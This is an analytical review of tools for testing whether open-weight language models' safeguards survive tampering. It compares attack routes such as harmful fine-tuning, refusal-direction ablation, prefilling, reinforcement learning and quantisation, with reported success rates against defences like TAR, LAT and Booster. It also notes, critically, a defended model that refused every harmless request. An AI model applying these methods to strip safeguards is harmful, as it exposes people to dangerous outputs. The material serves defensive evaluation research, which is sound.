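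TamperBench's entry for refusal ablation is the most doubtful. Hossain and colleagues list several types of attack in their review of earlier work, including the removal of refusal directions, and say that TamperBench implements each of them. But that attack is not among the nine they ran or in their detailed descriptions of the attacks. Anyone planning a test should assume it is missing unless they find it in the code.

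Dombrowski and colleagues mention that the Safety Gap Toolkit could be extended by adding jailbreaks to the training examples. The toolkit accepts any training text, so users could try this with their own examples, but they would have no published result to compare with. *AdversariaLLM* supplies harmful and harmless prompts for calculating a refusal direction, but includes no attack that removes that direction.

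TamperTest comes close to continued pretraining. One of its attacks trains all the weights to predict the text of biology papers. Dahlgren and Muhamed use 500 steps, 8 examples per step and up to 2,048 tokens per example, which allows at most

500 × 8 × 2,048 ≈ 8.2 million tokens

That is enough to teach a model something new, but the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 300 million tokens, about 37 times as many.

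The Safety Gap Toolkit steers activations while it compares candidate refusal directions, but the table lists this under refusal ablation, so the toolkit has a dash for activation steering. No tool lets a tester search for a direction that hides removed knowledge, as Łucki and colleagues did.

### How the count changes the ranking

The next table counts the same entries in four ways. The first column gives the number of tampering attacks as each paper presents them. The second counts the rows marked yes in the coverage table, excluding the two text-only rows ("French" counts as a yes). The third counts the five kinds of fine-tuning as one route, which leaves 11 routes. The fourth counts the three families: changing weights by training, changing weights without training, and changing activations.

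| Tool | Attacks in the paper | Routes, of 15 | Fine-tuning as one, of 11 | Families, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TamperBench | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Che and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| TamperTest | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety Gap | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AdversariaLLM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All five together | – | 9 | 5 | 3 |

TamperBench clearly has the most attacks. It covers as many routes as Che and colleagues, but fewer if all fine-tuning counts as one route. TamperTest has twice as many attacks as the Safety Gap Toolkit but covers a quarter as many routes, because its four attacks differ only in their training text. The five tools together seem to cover everything when counted by family, but six of the 15 routes are not fully implemented in any of them.

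Comparing toolkits only by the number of routes they cover can lead to a poor choice, because some routes matter more than others. TamperBench and the suite by Che and colleagues cover the most routes of any pair, with eight. Of the routes that any toolkit covers, they miss only refusal ablation, which requires no training and hardly affects the quality of the model's answers. TamperBench and the Safety Gap Toolkit together cover seven routes, including refusal ablation, so they are the better pair for a model that relies on refusals.

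A "yes" also doesn't show how thoroughly a toolkit tests a threat. Kuo and colleagues found that one version of refusal ablation could barely work while another worked well, and a toolkit with either version would count as testing that route.

### Why fine-tuning results don't predict refusal ablation

A toolkit that tests fine-tuning but leaves out refusal ablation can miss large differences between defences. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence against ablation, compares the two attacks on Llama-3.2-1B with several defences. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, every defended model scored within 0.07 of the undefended one. Under the most successful ablation attack, the same defences' scores differed by up to 0.83.

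A test based on fine-tuning alone would have made these defences look about equally useless, but some of them evidently make a large difference against ablation. The low score for the model defended with LAT is misleading, because after ablation it refused every harmless request in a test for excessive refusal. Its apparent safety came from refusing requests indiscriminately. The comparison also uses a single small model, with three random seeds.

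*INSEP* leaves fine-tuning out of its main tests because every defence fails under 100 steps of it, so the results don't separate the defences. That makes sense for deciding which defence works best against ablation. It would be a mistake when deciding whether to release a model, because the fact that every defence fails matters more there than which one best resists ablation.

Resistance to ablation doesn't predict resistance to fine-tuning either. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a form of safety training that uses probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations. The trained models resisted a new ablation attack in a test with 40 harmful prompts, but they did not withstand LoRA fine-tuning on 400 conversations, even when all 400 were harmless. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the safety training changed the weights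 only slightly and that further training overrides this change.

ReFAT, one of the models in TamperBench, was built to resist refusal ablation, which TamperBench doesn't include. Hossain and colleagues found that ReFAT gave little protection against the attacks they did run. Their results justify the conclusion that ReFAT doesn't stop fine-tuning, but they leave open whether it resists refusal ablation.

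It is harder to establish how common refusal ablation is in practice. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026), another defence paper, describes automated removal of refusals without training as the dominant way of tampering with open-weight models. Public tools automate the attack, including the search for a good direction, so the attacker needs little skill. But a team that has built a defence against ablation has a reason to consider it the main threat, and Casper and colleagues counted thousands of models that people had fine-tuned to disable their safeguards. Both methods are clearly in use, which is reason enough to test both.

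Developers of defences also commonly test only one route. *INSEP* reviewed earlier defences against ablation and found that each had been tested against at most one ablation attack. Casper and colleagues similarly write that research on tamper resistance has mainly dealt with fine-tuning, while a full assessment would also need to cover steering, editing, pruning and other changes.

### A study of tampering without training

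*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, the 2026 workshop paper that treats prefilling as tampering, tests the routes that someone running a model at home could use without training anything. It covers three models:

- Qwen3.5-9B, listed without any added safeguard
- SafeLM-1.7B-Instruct, whose developers built safety into the pretraining stage
- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a self-destructive safeguard, which is meant to ruin the model if someone fine-tunes it for harm.

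The researchers attacked each model in two ways. One combined a malicious system prompt with a prefilled answer, and the other removed the refusal direction from the activations while the model ran. They report that the rate of harmful answers on safety benchmarks rose substantially, and they conclude that safeguards designed to resist harmful fine-tuning remain brittle under these attacks, which require fewer resources than fine-tuning.

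The result makes sense for the self-destructive safeguard, because neither attack involves the training that would trigger the damage. SafeLM's result is more surprising, since one might expect safety learned during pretraining to be harder to bypass than refusals added at the end. Its safety apparently still depends partly on a direction that someone can remove, or on how the answer begins.

The design makes it hard to compare the three safeguards. The models also differ in size, developer and training, so a higher rate of harmful answers from one doesn't necessarily mean that its safeguard is worse. Because the system prompt and the prefill are used together, the results don't show how much each contributes.

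*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tests refusal ablation and prefilling on defences meant to survive fine-tuning, using three sets of harmful requests. The share of successful attacks rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the case. The attacks and results match those of Kuo and colleagues so closely that the two papers probably describe the same research, and they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

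None of the five tools covers prefilling, the first attack in the three-model study, and adding more tampering routes would not close that gap. The Safety Gap Toolkit covers the second attack, ablation, in the equivalent form that edits the weights. The attack suite in *INSEP* includes both prefilling and ablation but leaves out harmful fine-tuning, so a tester would have to combine it with a tool like TamperBench to cover all three.

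*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* recommends that developers test at the level of prompts, activations and weights before they release a model. Kuo and colleagues likewise want tests of open-weight safeguards to include attacks that need no training alongside fine-tuning. This seems right, and it would take few extra resources. Prefilling and system prompts need only ordinary use of the model, so a developer with the resources for a single fine-tuning search can test them too.

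### What AdversariaLLM adds

Ten of the twelve attacks in *AdversariaLLM* work with text. They include GCG, BEAST and PAIR, which Che and colleagues also used, and two attacks that span several messages. The other two attacks search over embeddings. One leaves its result as embeddings, while the other converts its result back into ordinary tokens and so belongs with the prompt attacks.

A developer who wanted to repeat Che and colleagues' comparison between tampering and prompts could use the toolbox to supply what TamperBench lacks. The toolbox records how many times an attack runs the model, how long it takes and how many arithmetic operations it uses. It records these separately for finding the attack and for generating answers with it. Some attacks need a long search and then work at once, while others need almost no search but hundreds of answers, and a single total would hide that difference.

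The developers spent much of their effort correcting errors in existing code, and their results show how much a toolkit's coverage of an attack can depend on these corrections. Some attacks search directly among tokens and can produce a sequence that no typed text would, because the model's software would split the same characters differently. In 3,000 runs of GCG, one such attack, a stricter filter caught 2% more of these sequences than earlier filters and made a difference in 94% of the runs. Together with other corrections to how text is converted to tokens, the filter raised the measured success of attacks by up to 28% on some models.

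That filter suits a hosted model, where users can send only text. Someone running an open-weight model can feed it any sequence of tokens, including those the filter rejects. Using the filter to test such a model may therefore make prompt attacks look slightly weaker than they are.

Hossain and colleagues found that their embedding attack raised harmfulness comparatively little in models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but they tried only one group of settings. The version in *AdversariaLLM* offers several search methods and limits, and checks the model's answers at every step of the search. Running it on the same models would help show whether they resist embedding attacks in general or only the settings already tried.

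### Routes that no tool covers

Five of the six routes without a full implementation produce a saved model: reinforcement learning, continued pretraining, quantisation, merging and editing. A tester can carry these out with other software and score the result with existing tools. TamperBench can run its evaluations on any saved model, and the Safety Gap Toolkit's evaluations work in a similar way. The sixth route, steering, requires new code because the change exists only while the model runs. In every case, the tester loses the automatic search for good settings, so the outcome depends more on the tester's skill.

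Reinforcement learning is probably the most serious omission among these. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) compares it with fine-tuning on examples and with refusal ablation, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. All three methods produced models that complied readily with harmful requests. The models fine-tuned on examples lost general ability as they became more compliant, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept theirs even as training continued.

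A model tampered with through reinforcement learning would therefore be more likely to stay within TamperBench's limit on lost ability. Its harmfulness scores might not be much higher, since fine-tuning already averages more than 0.8 on StrongREJECT. But the attacker would end up with a more capable model, and TamperBench would only partly reflect this because it reports the most harmful copy within a fixed limit.

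Quantisation is the easiest gap to close, because testing it requires only two evaluations and no training. *AdversariaLLM* makes users choose a number format explicitly, on the grounds that the choice can affect a model's robustness, but doesn't treat the choice as an attack. The Safety Gap study quantised its 405B model, but only in order to fine-tune it. A tester could isolate the effect of quantisation by evaluating the same model before and after it is quantised, without fine-tuning it.

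The lack of steering probably matters less for the unlearning methods that Łucki and colleagues studied. Steering recovered only slightly more knowledge from their RMU model than LoRA did, so a fine-tuning test would have exposed the same weakness. It would matter more for a model that withstands fine-tuning, because an attacker would then have a reason to try another method.

None of the five tools measures how well a safeguard survives merging, whether accidental or deliberate. The lack of editing tests is the least important gap, except for a model that its developer has protected by giving it false beliefs. A test of such a model should try to correct those beliefs.

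None of the tools combines routes either. TamperTest's fourth attack, which switches from harmless to harmful text, comes closest, but both stages use full fine-tuning. Testing every combination would be excessive. Testers could sensibly start by adding prefilling to whatever other attacks they run, since it takes almost no extra work and made refusal ablation much stronger in one of Kuo and colleagues' experiments.

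### Refusals and removed knowledge

Coverage also depends on what kind of safeguard the tools examine. The table leaves out *AdversariaLLM*, which tests refusals but doesn't change weights.

| Tool | Safeguards tested | Weights in the tampered models |
|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Removed knowledge and refusals | 8 billion |
| Safety Gap | Refusals | 0.5 to 72 billion, and 405 billion with separate code |
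| TamperTest | Removed knowledge | 0.6 to 8 billion |
| TamperBench | Refusals | 0.6 to 8 billion, with trial runs at 32 and 70 billion |

Together, the toolkits have tested nine ways to undo a model's refusals. They have tested six ways to recover removed knowledge, all in Che and colleagues' suite. TamperTest has also tested a partial version of continued pretraining, but mostly on models that had never had any knowledge removed.

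Hossain and colleagues describe their focus on refusals as a limitation and write that TamperBench can also test models that lack dangerous knowledge. TamperBench includes WMDP among its evaluations, but its search selects the settings that give the highest StrongREJECT score. A model can become very willing to answer biology questions without answering them more accurately. To test models for missing knowledge, a user would have to make the search maximize WMDP accuracy and supply training text about the missing subject, because the 1,350 harmful examples in the standard attacks were not chosen to teach a subject.

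The Safety Gap Toolkit is better prepared in one respect, because it already measures knowledge separately from compliance. Its existing attacks might well expose unlearning that only hides knowledge, but they would not show whether someone could teach the subject to a model that had really lost it. Testing that would require something close to the training in *Deep Ignorance*, which no tool provides.

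### Languages, images and agents

French is the only language besides English in which any of these tools trains a model. In the main tests by Hossain and colleagues, the French attack averaged a StrongREJECT score of 0.76 across the 21 models, against 0.82 for full fine-tuning in English. Training in French therefore revealed no general weakness that English training had missed, though poor machine translations may have weakened the French attack.

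This is weak evidence about other languages. French is closely related to English and well represented in most training data, so a defence built on English examples could well carry over. A language with little training data would be a harder test. A tester could also ask the final questions in another language, to see whether a model that still refuses in English also refuses in that language. The papers describe no such test.

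All five tools work with models that produce text, and they measure success by scoring written answers or counting correct choices. People can also fine-tune image generators, but StrongREJECT and WMDP cannot score images. A toolkit for image generators would need different measures of harm and general ability. It would probably also need to test different kinds of tampering, since these models may have no refusal behavior to remove. The gap is smaller for models that read images, because the same kinds of tampering apply to them as to text-only models. However, text-only tests would miss harmful requests that come as images.

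Hossain and colleagues cite the use of open-weight models in agents as one reason for building TamperBench, but none of its 13 evaluations has a model carry out a task with tools. They measure knowledge, mathematics, coding, conversation and willingness to answer harmful requests, and a model can score well on all of these and still fail at a task that takes fifty steps. The evaluations could also underestimate the danger, because a model might decline to explain a cyberattack and yet carry out the individual steps when they look like routine work.

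The gaps in coverage for agents and reinforcement learning are more serious together, because *Bait* found that tampering through reinforcement learning is very destructive for agents. A developer who releases a model for use in agents would currently have to build both the reinforcement learning attack and the agent test.

### The size and age of the models

Most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion weights or fewer. Hossain and colleagues tested two larger models, with 30 trials per attack instead of 40. The LoRA attack used only 64 harmful examples.

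| Attack | Model with about 8 billion weights | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful LoRA, Qwen3 | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Harmful LoRA, Llama 3 | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, Qwen3 | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |

Larger models were no better protected in these three comparisons. If the smaller models' scores come from the main tests, which used 1,350 examples, the larger models did no better even though they faced a weaker LoRA attack. Their higher LoRA scores may partly reflect better-written answers, so they don't prove that safeguards in larger models are more fragile.

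The Safety Gap results cover larger models. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate that support for quantised models could raise the toolkit's limit from about 300 billion weights to more than a trillion. A trillion weights take up 1,000 GB at one byte each and 500 GB at half a byte, so fitting them on the same machine would require quite strong compression. That compression could itself weaken a safeguard, so a tester would have to separate its effect from the attack's.

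Cost is a lesser obstacle. A full set of TamperBench's fine-tuning searches costs roughly $260 on an 8-billion-weight model. If cost rises in proportion to model size, the same searches would cost about $2,300 on a 70-billion-weight model. A developer that can train such a model can easily afford that. An independent researcher might have to run fewer trials, which would make the result weaker evidence of safety.

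None of the papers behind the five toolkits reports tests on a leading open-weight model of late 2026. The most recent models in the toolkits' rankings are from the Qwen3 family. Results on newer models come from separate studies with narrower aims. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, Olmo 3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2 with earlier models and finds that removing refusals has "not uniformly" become harder, but it covers no other kind of tampering.

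Adapting the existing tools to newer models takes some work. TamperTest supports Llama-style models and others with a compatible design. The Safety Gap Toolkit can fine-tune any model that the standard software can load, without changes. For refusal ablation, however, the user has to specify which parts of a new model write to the residual stream, and a mistake could leave some of the refusal direction in place. The model would then appear to resist refusal ablation even though the attack had not been properly tested.

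## What passing a set of tampering tests shows

Suppose a model withstands every attack in a toolkit. To conclude that its safeguard resists tampering, the developer has to assume four things:

1. The routes in the toolkit stand for the ones it leaves out.
2. The testers tried each route hard enough.
3. The scores track real harm.
4. The result holds for other models that use the same safeguard.

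A developer who makes a claim about only one model doesn't need the fourth assumption. If each of the four had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be a 41% chance that all of them were true. If one is false, the safeguard might still be strong, but passing the test would be weak evidence of that.

### Why a failure proves more than a pass

Passing a set of tampering tests shows only that those particular attempts failed. A successful attack establishes a weakness even if the toolkit is incomplete, because the tester can show the tampered model to other people, who can read its answers and check the scoring.

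The value of a pass depends on how often the toolkit would miss a weakness. Let m be the chance that a fragile model passes, and assume that a truly resistant one always does. Then a pass changes the odds that the model is resistant like this:

odds after = odds before × 1/m

Suppose one defence in ten resists tampering. If the toolkit wrongly passes 1% of fragile defences, a pass raises the chance that a defence is resistant from 10% to 92%. If it wrongly passes 45%, a pass raises the chance only to 20%.

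Hossain and colleagues used TamperBench to find an effective attack on each of the five models with added defences in their main comparison, but five is a small sample. A toolkit that missed 45% of fragile models would still catch all five about 5% of the time. All five also share a parent model, and their developers released them before TamperBench came out. TamperBench is more likely to miss a fragile model if the developer adjusted a new defence until it passed, because the adjustments remove the weaknesses that the toolkit can find and may leave others.

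### Whether the tested routes stand for the rest

The best evidence for this assumption comes from Che and colleagues, who described most of the variation in eleven attacks with three components. They also grouped the attacks by how similar their performance was across the models, and attacks with similar algorithms tended to fall into the same group. If this held generally, a tester could run only one attack from each group.

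TamperBench's six malicious fine-tuning attacks had average StrongREJECT scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the 21 models, so leaving out one of the six would probably not have made a fragile model look safe.

However, the three components describe only eleven chosen attacks on versions of one parent model. The eleven did not include refusal ablation, reinforcement learning, merging or quantisation, so the analysis can't show whether the tested attacks are representative of these.

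The correlations also depend on which safeguards the researchers included. If ten safeguards were developed without attack A or attack B in mind, the weak ones might fail against both and the strong ones might withstand both, so a tester could safely skip B. But a safeguard trained specifically against A may withstand A and still fail against B. Developers of tamper-resistant models often train against fine-tuning in a similar way.

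Kuo and colleagues found that refusal ablation defeated two such safeguards, TAR and SEAM, though TAR was more resistant. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar failures.

Testing a combined attack doesn't necessarily show how well a model resists each attack alone, either. Adding prefilling to refusal ablation made it much more effective on the smaller SEAM models but less effective on the smaller TAR models, so a tester who ran only the combination would have overestimated TAR's resistance to tampering.

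The assumption is therefore reasonable for variants of one technique but weak across different techniques. It is weakest for safeguards that developers trained against a tampering method in the toolkit, and these are the safeguards people most want to test.

### Whether the testers tried hard enough

Even many failed attempts leave room for a successful one. Suppose n independent attempts at an attack all fail. The highest success rate per attempt that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is

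q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 attempts, q is about 7%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

TamperBench's 40 trials are not independent, so the formula is only a rough guide. Its search should usually do better than random attempts. But if a safeguard holds completely until it suddenly breaks, the failed trials all look alike and provide little information for choosing the next one.

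The assumption is easiest to defend when the testers have more skill and computing than any likely attacker, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Other tests have been far less demanding, and Hossain and colleagues show how much this matters. They tuned the Booster defence against a weakened attack on Qwen3-8B. Under that attack, the model's harmfulness score was 0.56 without the defence and 0.07 with it. The defended model scored at least 0.82 under the full-strength attack, so a developer who had run only the weakened one could have reported an almost complete success.

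A single run can mislead in the same way. Qi and colleagues repeated the RepNoise test with different seeds. At two of the three step sizes, the worst of five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended model after the same attack. They could also reproduce the original figure, but it was for a single run, and anyone can repeat the attack.

Results also depend on when testers measure the model. Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and general ability did not decline steadily during fine-tuning and sometimes recovered for a while. Testers who measure safety only at the end could do so during a temporary recovery, while an attacker could keep an earlier, less safe copy.

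Attackers may also become more skilled after release. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that if attackers have an AI model to help with the engineering, tamper resistance mainly raises their costs. The post doesn't measure this, but the concern is plausible because released weights remain available for years while AI assistance improves. A developer should therefore judge a test's budget against future attackers as well as present ones.

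### Whether the scores track harm

StrongREJECT's automated scores agree with human ratings about as well as those of any comparable method, according to Hossain and colleagues, and they tend to rise with scores on other safety tests. TamperBench also limits how much ability a model can lose, which excludes many models that sound dangerous but no longer work well. Together, these are reasonable evidence that a large increase in the score reflects a real change in the model's behavior.

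A low score is harder to interpret. The safeguard may have worked, the model may be too damaged to answer, or the software may have scored the answer incorrectly. None of the toolkits measures whether the tampered model would help a person make more progress on a harmful project. Qi and colleagues warn against drawing broad safety conclusions from particular benchmarks, because models often retain "unlearned" information that is easy to recover.

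#### TAR in three toolkits

TAR shows how different the same defence can look in different tests.

| Study | Safeguard tested | Result under tampering | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | Removed biology knowledge | 0.36 on WMDP-Bio after the best attack, the lowest of eight methods | 0.12 for written answers before the attack, against 0.78 for the original model |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed | Removed biology knowledge | Last of 11 models, despite an average safety of 0.917 | 0.144 on average during the attack |
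| Hossain and colleagues | Refusals | Worst-case harmfulness 0.12 below the undefended model | 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before the attack, against about 0.45 for the undefended model |

All three found that TAR badly damages the model. This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which says that TAR preserves harmless abilities. The paper itself reports a loss, with accuracy on MMLU falling from 67.3% to 54.7%. Che and colleagues found a similar fall, from 64% to 54%. The damage to the model's writing was far worse, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test and couldn't show it, so on MMLU alone TAR looks like a usable defence despite the lost accuracy.

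The toolkits give different results for how well TAR resists tampering. In the eleven-attack study, TAR had the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy after the best attack. In TamperBench, its worst-case harmfulness was about 0.76, so at least one attack removed most of its protection.

This is partly because the studies tested TAR for different purposes. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers reported only marginal success at preserving refusals. TamperBench therefore tested TAR on the task it was worse at, and the result is weak evidence about the biology version.

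The amount of training differed too. The abstract claims that TAR resists hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Che and colleagues report fine-tuning for at most 16 steps, so they could not check this. TamperTest's 500 steps were enough, but unreadable answers may have inflated its safety score. When Qi and colleagues trained the biology version for 1,000 steps with several random seeds, it failed in some runs. The evidence fits a defence that delays short attacks on removed knowledge but has drawbacks that few developers would accept.

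TAR came last of the 11 models in TamperTest because the score also counts general ability, which had collapsed in TAR's case, so its rank is not evidence that it is the easiest to tamper with. In the eleven-attack study, a developer who saw only the accuracy after tampering could have been misled into calling TAR the best of the eight methods.

#### LAT in three toolkits

LAT seems to do well in one toolkit and badly in the others. In TamperTest, it ranked highest of the three defences, but its lead over the undefended baseline was too small to mean much.

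Che and colleagues tested the unlearning method RMU with and without LAT, which allows a more direct comparison. The best tampering attack raised biology accuracy from 0.26 to 0.57 without LAT (31 points) and from 0.32 to 0.64 with it (32 points). In TamperBench, the model defended with LAT refused about as rarely as the undefended one after malicious tampering.

The three sets of results are compatible. None shows that LAT makes a model noticeably harder to tamper with, though LAT may still be useful against prompt-based attacks.

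### Whether the result holds for other models

Weaknesses seem to carry over well from one model to another. In TamperBench, the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which came from three families, had average scores between 0.82 and 0.85 after malicious attacks and worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90. The few larger models that Hossain and colleagues tried were about as vulnerable. Developers can expect another ordinary chat model of this kind to fail too.

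Successful defences carry over less well between models. TamperBench's own implementation of TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but had no effect on the Llama 3 8B base model or on Qwen3-8B. The tuned version of Booster that worked well on Qwen3-8B under the weakened attack was much less effective on the Llama 3 8B base model. Both models scored 0.56 without Booster, but the Llama model still scored 0.41 with it.

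A plausible explanation for the difference is that an attacker can fine-tune almost any open-weight model with the same standard method, while a defence has to shape the internals of a particular model and may need different settings for each one. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* concludes that refusal removal has not become uniformly harder, so a newer model isn't necessarily safer. A developer who adds a defence to a new model should therefore test that model, even if the defence passed on an earlier one.

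### A representative set or every route?

One view is that a small, varied set of attacks is enough. Such a set costs less, more people can run it, and everyone's results are comparable. Evidence that attacks share mechanisms supports this view, as does Che and colleagues' finding that the best sets for predicting the success of prompt attacks usually mixed several kinds of attack.

Qi and colleagues take the opposing view, starting from what attackers can do. They argue that a developer who claims very general durability must test the safeguard against the whole space of possible weight changes, and that otherwise the developer should describe a narrower threat and test thoroughly against that.

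How much passing a set of tampering tests shows depends partly on the kind of tampering in question. Qi and colleagues distinguish average-case safety, where the concern is that ordinary users might remove a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security, where nobody should be able to remove it on purpose. A developer could learn a lot about accidental tampering from a few realistic customer tasks, because a representative sample is a good way to estimate an average. Testing a few malicious attacks shows much less about what a determined person could do, because the most harmful attack may be unlike the others.

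No one can test routes that haven't been invented yet, but testing every known route is more realistic than it sounds. The 15 known routes and their 105 pairs make 120 attacks, or 4,800 trials at 40 trials each. If each trial took as long as a TamperBench fine-tuning trial on an 8-billion-weight model, about 24 minutes at $2 an hour, the total would be around $3,800. Attacks that use reinforcement learning or continued pretraining would cost considerably more. For small models, a greater obstacle than cost is that nobody has written and checked the code for all these attacks.

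A small set of attacks is enough to reject a safeguard, because one convincing success shows that it can be broken. It makes sense to start with the attacks that need the fewest resources or have worked most often, and to stop if one succeeds. Every model in TamperBench would have failed at this stage.

The disagreement matters most for the rare model that passes the tests. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are the best candidates so far, since they withstood far more fine-tuning than any toolkit applies. Another standard fine-tuning attack would reveal little new about them. A better test would target how the safeguard works. These models lack certain knowledge, so the tester could fine-tune them on text from sources that the developers did not try, merge in a model that has the knowledge, or supply the missing documents in the prompt.
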